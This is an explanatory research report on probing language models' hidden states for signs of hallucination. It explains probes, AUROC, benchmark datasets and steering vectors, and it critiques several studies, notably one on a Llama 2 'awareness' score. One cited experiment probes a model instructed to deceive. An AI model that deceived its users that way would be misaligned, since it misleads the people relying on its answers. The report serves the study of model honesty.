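# Do language models know when they hallucinate? Truthfulness directions in hidden states and their transfer from short answers to long outputs

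## Hidden states, hallucinations and three senses of "know"

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. A model that correctly completes "The capital of Connecticut is" with "Hartford" may answer a more obscure question with an invented name, in the same confident tone. Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. Since about 2022, several groups have found that a simple classifier can often separate correct answers from wrong ones using the numbers a model computes internally while it produces an answer. Some conclude that the model "knows" when it hallucinates. Whether they are right depends largely on what "know" means.

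The Connecticut sentence comes from Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, and it is a convenient one to follow through a model. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe two steps at each layer. A mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector at "is" can take in something from "capital" and "Connecticut". A small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, leaving out a rescaling step,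 as

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where ℓ is the number of the layer, Attn is the attention step and MLP is the small network. The vector for one token after one layer is a hidden state. It usually contains several thousand numbers. If "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" makes six tokens, a model with 32 layers computes 192 hidden states for it, so anyone who wants to examine "the" internal state has to choose a layer and a token.

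The model converts the last-layer hidden state at "is" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Hartford" should receive a high probability and "banana" almost none. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. The last-layer hidden state at "is" therefore determines the next token under greedy decoding, but only the probabilities under sampling. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden states at "is" cannot reflect which city was sampled, but those at "Hartford" can. "Hartford" is the exact answer token, meaning the token whose change would alter whether the answer is correct.

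### Two meanings of hallucination

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements. In one of its examples, a widely used chatbot was asked for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation and gave three different titles, all wrong. The paper attributes hallucinations partly to the text a model learns from, which carries no true/false labels and includes arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, that follow no pattern the model could learn. It also attributes them to grading that encourages guessing, since a guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" earns nothing.

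In an older sense, "hallucination" means output that is unfaithful to a source text. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the word entered the field through machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the sentence being translated, and summarisation researchers then adopted it. In one of the paper's examples, a news article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations, and the model's summary contradicts the article by saying the company exceeded them. A model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse, makes a different kind of error, because its answer is false about the world and there is no source text to contradict.

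An answer can be a hallucination under one of these two meanings but not the other. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that a summarisation researcher might count this as a hallucination and a question-answering researcher might not. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucination (conflict with world knowledge) from faithfulness hallucination (conflict with the instructions or with other text in the context). *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that some researchers would go further and reserve "hallucination" for a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use.

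Most of the probing experiments concern false statements about the world, and that is what "hallucination" means below unless the text mentions a source. The literature uses the term loosely, and a "hallucination detector" is often just a detector of wrong answers. Orgad and colleagues, for example, count every error a model makes, including biased answers and failures of common-sense reasoning.

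### Probes and how to score them

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts some property of the text, here whether an answer is wrong. Most of the probes in this field are linear. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, give the usual formula:

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. The sigmoid function σ then converts the total into a value between 0 and 1, which is the estimated probability of an error.

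As an example with a hidden state of only two numbers, let w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A correct answer with h = (0.5, 2) gives 1 − 2 − 1 = −2, and σ(−2) is about 0.12. A wrong answer with h = (2, 1) gives 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. To train the probe, researchers collect many answers labeled right or wrong, record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and fit w and b so that p matches the labels, without changing the language model. They then test the probe on answers that were not used for fitting.

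Since w has as many entries as h, it is also an arrow in the space of hidden states. The score depends only on how far h lies along that arrow: moving h at right angles to w leaves p exactly where it was, and b merely shifts the point at which p passes 0.5. This is why papers speak of a truthfulness direction. (A probe that predicts errors has its w pointing towards error, and the truthfulness direction is then −w.)

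The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a random wrong answer a higher score than a random correct one. Suppose a detector scores two wrong answers 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a correct one. The 0.9 is higher than all three correct answers' scores, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.0.

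AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that scored every answer between 0.98 and 0.99 could still reach 1.0, and users can't choose a threshold from AUROC alone. Some papers therefore also report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of errors a detector catches when its threshold lets it wrongly flag at most, say, 10% of the correct items. In the example above, any threshold low enough to catch the error at 0.4 also flags the correct answer at 0.6, which is a third of the correct answers, so recall at a 10% false-positive rate is one half. This stricter measure matters most where errors are rare. In a reply with 100 names and dates, ten of them false, a detector with 70% recall at that rate would flag seven false ones and nine true ones.

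### Datasets and rival detectors

A handful of datasets recur throughout the experiments.

| Dataset | What it contains | Typical length of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions with short reference answers | A few words |
| SimpleQA | About 4,000 difficult factual questions; graders mark each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted | A few words |
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, with true and false reference answers | A sentence |
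| HaluEval | Questions, dialogues and documents, each with a correct response and a plausible false one written by ChatGPT | A few words to a short summary |
| LongFact | 2,280 prompts that ask for detailed factual accounts | Several paragraphs |
| FActScore | Requests for biographies, with a procedure that splits each biography into single claims and checks them against Wikipedia | One or more paragraphs |

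SimpleQA's third grade, for questions a model declines to answer, matters because accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model hallucinates. OpenAI reported that o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini had about the same accuracy, 22%, but answered only 26% wrongly because it declined to answer the rest.

A probe needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, so it should outperform methods that need less. The least demanding of these is token probability. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) computes the probability of an answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.72. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so a common variant takes the n-th root for an answer of n tokens, which here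 gives about 0.85. Other versions use the probability of the least likely token, or the entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens.

One weakness of token probability is that a model may divide it among several wordings of the same answer. Semantic entropy addresses this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same, and computing −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the samples. If nine of ten samples name Hartford and one names New Haven, the result is about 0.33 (using natural logarithms). If all ten name different cities, it is 2.30. The method requires many extra runs of the model and tends to miss errors that the model repeats every time. A third approach, P(True), gives the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of the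 token "True" as the score.

Papers on this topic use "long-form" in different senses. Orgad and colleagues apply it to unrestricted replies to a single question, such as a sentence about Hartford. Obeso and colleagues apply it to replies of several paragraphs that contain many claims. One paper discussed below says that SimpleQA "allows long form answers", although a single name or date is usually enough to answer its questions. A result on "long-form generation" may therefore concern one claim or many. This report uses "short answer" for a reply that makes one checkable claim and "long output" for a reply of several sentences or paragraphs that makes many.

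### Three senses of "know"

In its weakest sense, "the model knows" means that an outside classifier can decode correctness from the hidden states. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) say that a model knows something to the degree that a linear observer can predict it from a hidden state, and expresses it to the degree that such an observer can predict it from the answer. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by ranking. For each question, they pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and measure the share of pairs in which a scoring method puts the correct answer higher, a measure closely related to AUROC. The scoring method may be a probe or an output probability, and they speak of "hidden knowledge" when the probe ranks answers better than every output-based score.

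Decodability requires a probe that succeeds on new examples, and evidence that its success comes from the hidden states rather than the probe itself. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can find patterns in noise. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task with randomly assigned labels; if the probe does nearly as well on those, its score on the real labels means little. A second check is whether the visible text or the output probabilities would predict the labels just as well. Villuri and colleagues, for example, asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, as half of them did. The model answered YES every time, yet a linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Much of the information was also in the model's output scores. The gap between the scores for YES and NO ranked the conclusions with an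 AUROC of 0.89, but it favoured YES in every case. Shifting the cut-off by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

A stronger sense is that the model uses the information when it writes. Herrmann and Levinstein make such use one of their four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief; the others are accuracy, coherence and uniformity across subjects. No probe score can establish it, since a hidden state may carry leftovers from earlier processing that later layers ignore. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) adds that sampling noise correlates slightly even with directions the network does not use, which can help a probe to a high score along the wrong direction. The test has to be an intervention. One can delete the component of the hidden state along the probe's direction,

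h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and see whether the output changes, or transplant that component from one input to another. A change is evidence of use, provided the deletion did not damage something else. The absence of a change settles less, because the model may hold the same information in a second place.

Such tests give mixed results. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by splitting the model's hidden state into thousands of learned components. The model judged statements True or False under an instruction to deceive. Only 22 of the 200 components with the most weight in the probe were also among the 200 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing a set of these shared components flipped 13% of the answers, or up to 27% with a larger set. Removing the same number of components that mattered mainly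 to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. So part of what the probe detects does affect the answer. But nearly all the flips were from True to False, whatever the facts, so the result does not show that the model bases its answers on a representation of what is true.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of use in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions made from SimpleQA, with the option to abstain. Adding a "high confidence" vector to its hidden states made it abstain less often, and adding the opposite vector made it abstain more often. They built the vector by contrasting confident with unconfident answers, all of them correct, so the experiment shows that the model uses confidence, which usually goes with correctness but is distinct from it.

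Finally, "know" can mean that the model can report whether its answer is right. Accurate reports are not quite enough, since a model might have learned which kinds of question tend to be hard. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites a definition of introspection that also requires a causal connection between the internal state and the report. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for this connection in Gemma 3 27B, mainly on TriviaQA. They found that a confidence signal forms at the line break just after the answer, and that the model uses it later when asked for a rating. When they replaced the hidden state at that line break in a high-confidence answer with one from a low-confidence answer, the stated rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. This is good evidence of a causal connection, but the evidence for accuracy is weaker, as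 the stated ratings separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.71.

A model's reports can also be less accurate than what a probe recovers. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), probes on a forecasting model recovered well-calibrated confidence, while the model's stated probabilities were overconfident. Researchers still dispute whether models have any special access to their own states. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a model's advantage in describing its own activations comes from its architecture, since the model already computes in that space, and is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

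## Comparing a model's reaction to right and wrong answers

Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, asked whether a model's hidden states differ after a right answer and after a wrong one, and concluded that language models "do possess awareness of hallucination". Other researchers had already trained classifiers on hidden states to catch errors, but Duan and colleagues trained none because they wanted to see what the difference consists of. They studied three Llama 2 models from Meta: the base versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter chat version that Meta had trained further to follow instructions.

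### Three hidden states and one score

One of their questions is what happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds. The dataset supplies a right answer, "Nothing happens", and a wrong one, "You grow watermelons in your stomach". Duan and colleagues gave the model the question with the wrong answer, then the question with the right answer, and recorded three hidden states from the last layer:

- s1, at the last token of the question
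- s2, at the last token of the wrong answer
- s3, at the last token of the right answer

s1 is the same in both runs because it comes before the answer. As a last-layer state, it reflects the model's predictions about what follows the question, while s2 and s3 reflect its predictions about what follows a complete answer.

The researchers compared these states by cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). It equals 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, whatever their lengths. They then defined an awareness score for each question:

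awareness = cos(s1, s2) − cos(s1, s3)

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with s1 = (3, 4), s2 = (4, 3) and s3 = (5, 0). Each vector has length 5. The similarity of s1 and s2 is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, and that of s1 and s3 is 15/25 = 0.60, so the score is 0.96 − 0.60 = 0.36. In this example, the right answer changes the state's direction more than the wrong answer does. If s2 and s3 were swapped, the score would be −0.36.

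The definition doesn't determine whether the score should be positive or negative. One could argue that a wrong answer should turn the state further because it is the bigger surprise. Duan and colleagues say that an average score significantly above or below zero indicates some awareness of hallucination.

### The scores

Duan and colleagues averaged the score over all the questions in Lin, Hilton and Evans's *TruthfulQA*. They also drew 1,000 question-answering items at random from HaluEval. Each item comes with a Wikipedia excerpt, which they placed before the question in one run and left out in another.

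| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval, no reference text | HaluEval, with reference text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.051 | 0.044 | 0.137 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.039 | 0.085 | 0.144 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.035 | −0.162 | 0.074 |

Eight of the nine averages are positive, and all eight are statistically significant, but the effects on TruthfulQA are modest. A t-statistic is an average divided by its standard error, and for the base 7B model it was 10.69. Dividing that by the square root of 817, the number of questions, puts the average 0.37 standard deviations above zero. If the scores follow a normal curve, which Duan and colleagues report having checked, about 65% of the questions had a positive score. On the rest, the wrong answer turned the state further.

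Duan and colleagues also conclude that larger and chat-tuned models are less aware of hallucination, and suggest overconfidence as the reason. The evidence for the larger model is weak. Its TruthfulQA scores vary less from question to question, so the same calculation puts its average 0.43 standard deviations above zero, higher than the smaller model's. On HaluEval, even its raw average is higher.

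Duan and colleagues also infer that inducing a model to hallucinate raises its awareness. They base this on 437 TruthfulQA questions that came from an adversarial procedure and are more likely to draw wrong answers. The base 7B model averaged 0.057 on these and 0.044 on the other 380, and the other two models showed similar gaps. But they tested only whether each average differed from zero, not whether the two differed from each other. The t-statistics they report imply gaps of between 1.4 and 1.9 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. The experiment also didn't induce the model to hallucinate, since the model only read answers that the dataset supplied.

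### The negative score

The ninth average, −0.162 for the chat model on HaluEval without reference text, is the largest in the table in absolute size. Duan and colleagues mark it "ns", for not significant, with a p-value of 1. That p-value comes from a one-tailed test, which can only detect an average above zero. *Failing the Future*, a report of three unsuccessful attempts to replicate a psychology experiment, explains that in such a test, a result in the unpredicted direction cannot count as significant, however extreme.

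The t-statistic here was −23.94, which would have been the second-strongest result in the table under a two-tailed test. By the same conversion as before, the wrong answer turned the state further than the right one did on nearly four out of five questions.

This is a serious problem for the paper's main finding that a right answer changes the final state more than a wrong one does. Using the score to tell wrong answers from right ones requires deciding which sign indicates a wrong answer, even if any nonzero average counts as awareness under the paper's definition. With the chat model, the rule "the answer that turns the state less is the wrong one" would do somewhat better than chance on TruthfulQA and far worse than chance on HaluEval.

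Adding the Wikipedia excerpt raised the chat model's average to 0.074 and also raised the averages of the two base models. Duan and colleagues conclude that relevant knowledge helps a model identify hallucinated answers. *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) provides some behavioural support. When ChatGPT was asked whether answers from the HaluEval dataset were hallucinated, its accuracy rose from 62.6% to 76.8% if it was also given relevant facts. However, the excerpt usually contains the right answer or the facts needed to work it out, so the test compares an answer that agrees with the supplied text with one that conflicts with it. The higher scores may therefore reflect conflict with a source, which is the second meaning of hallucination, and show little about what the model knew beforehand.

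### Encouraging and discouraging prompts

Duan and colleagues then tried to connect the score with the model's confidence. They wrote encouraging prompts, such as "You excel in answering the following question with expertise", and discouraging ones, such as "You have limited expertise in answering the following question". In what they call pro-prompting, the encouraging prompt comes before the question paired with the right answer, and the discouraging prompt comes before the question paired with the wrong answer. Anti-prompting swaps the two prompts.

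The base 7B model's average score was 0.098 with pro-prompting, 0.051 with no prompt and 0.012 with anti-prompting. The chat model's averages were 0.087, 0.035 and −0.014, respectively. Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that the score aligns closely with the model's internal confidence in the answers.

A little algebra shows why it is poor evidence. Write W for cos(s1, s2), the similarity after the wrong answer, and R for cos(s1, s3), the similarity after the right answer, with a subscript for the encouraging (e) or discouraging (d) prompt. Then

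pro = W_d − R_e

anti = W_e − R_d

pro − anti = (W_d − W_e) + (R_d − R_e)

The last line contains only differences between prompts. If a discouraging prompt keeps the final state closer to s1 after any answer, right or wrong, pro-prompting will score higher than anti-prompting even though the model is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The average of the two conditions is more informative because it equals the average awareness score one would get by putting the same prompt before both answers. This average is 0.055 for the base model and 0.037 for the chat model, compared with 0.051 and 0.035 without a prompt. So when the prompts balance out, the gap between right and wrong answers is almost the same as without a prompt. Testing the claim about confidence would require comparing W_e − R_e with W_d − R_d, but Duan and colleagues do not report those figures.

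### Length and wording

Comparing s2 with s3 holds the question fixed, but the two answers differ in more than truth. "Nothing happens" has two words, and "You grow watermelons in your stomach" has six. A last-layer state is mainly a prediction of the next token, which depends on whether the text so far is a fragment or a full sentence. Duan and colleagues describe no control for answer length or style.

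Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that HaluEval's wrong answers average 11.2 words and its right ones 2.3. Li and colleagues, who built HaluEval, took the right answers from an existing dataset, HotpotQA, where an answer may be a single word such as "Conservative". They had ChatGPT write the wrong answers and told it to use only about five more words than the right answer, but it did not keep to that limit. Namjoo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on six surface features, including the number of words and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.973.

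TruthfulQA has a milder version of the problem. Its questions invite misconceptions, so the true answer is often a denial. According to the project page of *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The same six features reach an AUROC of 0.715 on TruthfulQA. That figure comes from a newer set of answer pairs, announced in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* in 2025, in which the wrong answers were chosen to be similar in format and length to the right ones where possible. Duan and colleagues did their work a year earlier, and their pairs were probably no better matched.

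Length can't explain everything in the table, because all three models were given HaluEval answers with the same length imbalance, yet without reference text the two base models had positive averages and the chat model had a negative one. But length could still produce a difference between s2 and s3, of either sign, in a model with no information about which answer is true. Computing the score for two wrong answers to the same question, one short and one long, would have been a useful control.

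*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports the same imbalance in answers a Mistral model generated itself, with wrong answers tending to be longer than right ones. It also reports that simple length statistics often match or beat more elaborate hallucination detectors.

### The two transition directions

The awareness score reduces each pair of answers to a single number. To find out where in the space of hidden states the difference lies, Duan and colleagues computed two "transition vectors" for each question:

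v_corr = s1 − s3

v_halluc = s1 − s2

They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to each set of vectors. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors v varies most, which is the unit vector d that maximizes the variance of v·d. They call the result for the right answers the "correct direction" and the result for the wrong answers the "hallucinated direction".

To interpret these directions, the researchers took each one's dot product with the vectors the model uses to score the tokens in its vocabulary. The ten highest-scoring tokens for the correct direction were "Correct", "Register", "YES", "Answer" (in two forms), "Right", "Given", "answered", "Original" and "Introduction". For the hallucinated direction, they were "Sad", "Reference", "automatisch" (German for "automatic"), "Given", "Original", "nearest", "Ev", "False", "false" and "Thus".

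Duan and colleagues say that most of these tokens relate to truthfulness. That is fair for the first list if "Answer" and "answered" count. In the second list, only "False" and "false" clearly qualify. "Given" and "Original" appear in both lists. Both lists come from a single model and dataset, the chat model on HaluEval, which gave the strongly negative score.

The method does little to isolate truth. Standard PCA first subtracts the average vector, which removes any shift that all right answers share and leaves only how they differ from one another, such as how a "yes" differs from a person's name. Without the subtraction, the first component tends to lie close to the average displacement from question to answer, and much of that displacement may reflect only that the text now contains an answer, right or wrong. Neither version contrasts right answers with wrong ones. PCA also does not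 determine the sign of the direction, since d and −d capture the same variance, and reversing the sign would replace the ten highest-scoring tokens with the ten lowest.

As a check, Duan and colleagues measured how far each transition vector extends along its own direction and regressed the result on the awareness score. The slopes were about 0.9, and the score accounted for 36% of the variance for wrong answers and 32% for right ones. Some relationship is expected because both quantities come from the same three hidden states. For example, a larger displacement from s1 to s3 tends to lower cos(s1, s3), which raises the awareness score.

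More importantly, they projected wrong answers only onto the hallucinated direction and right answers only onto the correct direction, but a detector has to place both kinds of answer on one scale. The paper reports no AUROC or accuracy for either direction, on held-out questions or on the questions used to derive the direction, so it does not establish decodability, the weakest sense of "know".

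### Blocking attention to the question

Another experiment asks how much the final state depends on the question. At each layer, attention gives every earlier token a raw score and converts the scores into weights with an exponential function. Setting a score to minus infinity makes the weight zero. Duan and colleagues did this for every link from the last token of the input to a token of the question, in layer 20 and all the layers above it. They then measured how far the final state had moved, as the length of the difference between the states with and without blocking:

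e_halluc = ‖s2 − s2ᴮ‖

e_corr = ‖s3 − s3ᴮ‖

where the superscript B marks a state computed with blocking. On HaluEval, in all three models, the state moved further after right answers than after wrong ones. Duan and colleagues conclude that taking information directly from the question is crucial for producing correct answers.

Answer length could also explain the difference. The blocking cuts only the direct route from the question to the last token, so information from the question can still reach the last token through the earlier words of the answer. An eleven-word answer has many such words and a one-word answer may have none, so the blocking should matter more for short answers, which in HaluEval are the right ones. Duan and colleagues did not test this.

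They also varied the layer where the blocking began, from 0 to 30 in steps of 5. The gap e_corr − e_halluc shrank as the starting layer moved from 0 to 10, grew from 10 to 20, and then shrank again. They infer from the increase between 10 and 20 that middle layers are best at detecting hallucinations. But each run blocks every layer from the starting point upwards, so starting at layer 10 blocks the same layers as starting at layer 20, plus layers 10 to 19. Blocking those additional layers made the gap between right and wrong answers smaller, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model uses the question in those layers to tell the two apart.

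Later work with a better design supports part of the idea. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using answers the models had generated themselves. They trained a probe to detect wrong answers, then blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". This flipped the probe's classification of some answers. For others, the probe's output hardly changed, even when the researchers deleted the question and gave the model only the answer. As a control, which the earlier study lacked, they also blocked randomly chosen question words, and this had a negligible effect. The answers whose classification depended on the question were more often correct and tended to concern better-known subjects. So the link between correctness and attention to the question may be real, but for many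 answers the probe can classify them from their wording alone.

### Steering with the correct direction

Finally, Duan and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination by changing the hidden states during generation. At each step, they multiplied the correct direction by 100 and added it to the last-layer state, from which the model then chose the next token. They show ten questions, each with its reference text, on which the altered answer matched the true one better than the original did. When asked whether Randal Kleiser and Kyle Schickner have the same nationality, the model had originally replied "No" and then called both men American. With the added vector, it replied "Yes".

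At the last layer such a vector can do only one thing. The model scores each token by the dot product of the hidden state with that token's own vector u. Leaving out a rescaling step, the change is

u·(h + 100d) = u·h + 100(u·d)

The second term doesn't depend on h, so each token's bonus is the same at every step and for every question. If u·d were 0.02 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", the odds of "Yes" against "No" would rise by a factor of e², or about 7, even when "No" is right. The tokens in the list above, including "YES", are by definition those with the largest bonuses.

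Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, observed this mechanism in a different setting. They trained a last-layer vector to improve the mathematical reasoning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that it mostly raised the probability of starting the reply with "To". Appending "To" to the prompt instead of using the vector produced about three quarters of the vector's accuracy gain.

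Some of the ten corrections are harder to explain as a general push towards "yes". In one, the answer changed from Nemesis to Run-D.M.C., and in another from Randall Fried to Rick Telander. But a constant bonus can tip a close decision either way, and Duan and colleagues selected the examples because they had improved. In three of the ten, the original reply already contained the right answer and the change only shortened it. One altered answer is "1979 Caltech", where the true answer is "Caltech". The paper gives no overall score for the method and no count of right answers that became wrong, so the examples can't show whether the method reduces hallucination.

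### Reading wrong answers and producing them

Duan and colleagues aimed to find out whether a model's hidden states differ when it answers correctly and when it hallucinates. In the main experiments, however, the model read answers written by people or ChatGPT instead of generating its own. The model may assign a low probability to a wrong answer from another source, and its hidden states could reflect that. Under greedy decoding, a model's own errors consist of the tokens to which it gave the highest probability, so they may not stand out in the same way. The next section describes a case in which directions computed from supplied pairs failed on text the model had generated.

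A difference in hidden states also doesn't mean that the model can report it. Li and colleagues gave Llama 2-Chat 7B a question from HaluEval with either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random, and asked whether the answer was hallucinated. It was correct 49.6% of the time, which is about chance. Duan and colleagues got their t-statistic of −23.94 from the same model on the same kind of data. Either its hidden states held information about correctness that it could not report, or they differed for some other reason, such as the length of the answers.

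Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not distinguish between kinds of hallucination, such as invented facts and logical inconsistencies, and that they tested only conventional question answering. They also say that more effective ways to reduce hallucination still need to be developed. They do not list the use of supplied answers or the differences in length as limitations. They do acknowledge that they took hidden states only from the last layer, on the grounds that it alone directly influences the output. However, they interpret their attention experiment as favouring the middle layers, and they cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on middle layers detected errors more accurately.

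## Computing a truthfulness direction and testing it on the model's own answers

Most work starts by contrasting right answers with wrong ones, though Duan and colleagues did not do this to find their transition directions. Researchers label a set of hidden states as right or wrong, then compute a direction from them with one of three standard methods.

### Three ways to compute a direction

Suppose two correct answers have the hidden states (2, 1) and (4, 3), and two wrong answers have (1, 2) and (1, 4). The correct ones average (3, 2) and the wrong ones (1, 3). The simplest direction is the difference of the class means:

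δ = μ_wrong − μ_correct = (1, 3) − (3, 2) = (−2, 1)

It points from correct towards wrong, so a higher score means a likelier error. To score a new answer at (2, 3), subtract the midpoint of the two means, (2, 2.5), and take the dot product with δ:

(0, 0.5)·(−2, 1) = 0.5

The score is positive, so the new answer falls just on the side of the wrong answers. By the same rule, the correct answers score −1.5 and −3.5, and the wrong ones score 1.5 and 3.5.

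This method ignores how the answers within a class scatter. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes the scatter into account through the within-class covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number in the hidden state varies and how pairs of numbers vary together. Here Σ has the rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), its inverse has the rows (4, −2) and (−2, 2), and the LDA direction is

Σ⁻¹δ = (−10, 6)

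The new answer scores 3 and is still on the wrong side. But an answer at (0, −1) scores 0.5 with δ and −1 with LDA, so the two methods would classify it differently.

LDA is hard to apply to real hidden states. With 4,096 numbers per state, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a few thousand labelled answers are too few to estimate them reliably. Shrinkage LDA therefore blends the estimated Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix. The more weight the identity matrix gets, the closer the resulting direction is to δ.

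The third method is logistic regression, which fits the probe p = σ(w·h + b) directly. With y = 1 for a wrong answer and y = 0 for a correct one, it looks for the w and b that minimise

−sum over answers of [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The last term is the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. If λ is zero and a straight line can separate the classes, w grows without limit and its direction approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. In the example that direction is (−1, 1), and it depends on the closest pair of answers from opposite classes, (2, 1) and (1, 2). Moving the wrong answer at (1, 4) to (1, 10) would change δ to (−2, 4) but would not change this direction. A very strong penalty turns w towards δ instead.

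Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proved that logistic regression and LDA find the same direction if both classes follow bell curves with the same covariance and the data are unlimited. They still preferred plain δ because logistic regression can tilt w away from the truth direction. This happens when the model represents an unrelated feature along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction. The tilt reduces interference from that feature and improves classification, but it makes w a worse guess at how the model represents truth.

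### Early experiments on true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small nonlinear neural network to classify 6,084 statements about six topics as true or false. They made most of the false statements by swapping entries in a table, so that "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" became "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They always tested the classifier on a topic left out of training. At the best layer, it classified 71% of the statements correctly with OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta, and 83% with Llama 2 7B. A similar classifier that used text representations from BERT, an older language model, was correct on 54%.

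Marks and Tegmark tested whether a linear probe was enough, using Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and on similar ones with "smaller", correctly classified over 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They also tested whether the model uses the directions these probes find. In the 13B model, they computed two directions from statements about cities and added each to the hidden states of false statements about Spanish words. Adding δ closed 77% of the gap between the model's average verdicts on false and true statements, while adding the logistic regression direction closed only 13%, although the two probes were about equally accurate. In the 70B model, the two directions worked about equally well.

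One of Marks and Tegmark's controls weakens their causal result. A difference of means computed from non-factual text with likely and unlikely last words closed 70% of the same gap, though as a probe for truth it did worse than chance on some datasets. They also excluded question answering. They treat "What country is Paris in? France" as having no truth value, so their results don't necessarily apply to answers.

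### The mean shift in paired answers

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared the estimators on right and wrong answers supplied by datasets. They used the base models Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and tested each on TruthfulQA, the dialogue part of HaluEval, and FaithDial, a set of dialogues in which replies should stay faithful to a supplied text. "Hallucination" therefore covers both meanings here. They took the hidden state at the last token, at whichever layer worked best, and averaged the results over the nine model-dataset pairs.

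| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| δ alone | 0.834 |
| δ and four further directions | 0.891 |
| Shrinkage LDA | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with an L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| What is left after deleting δ | 0.499 |

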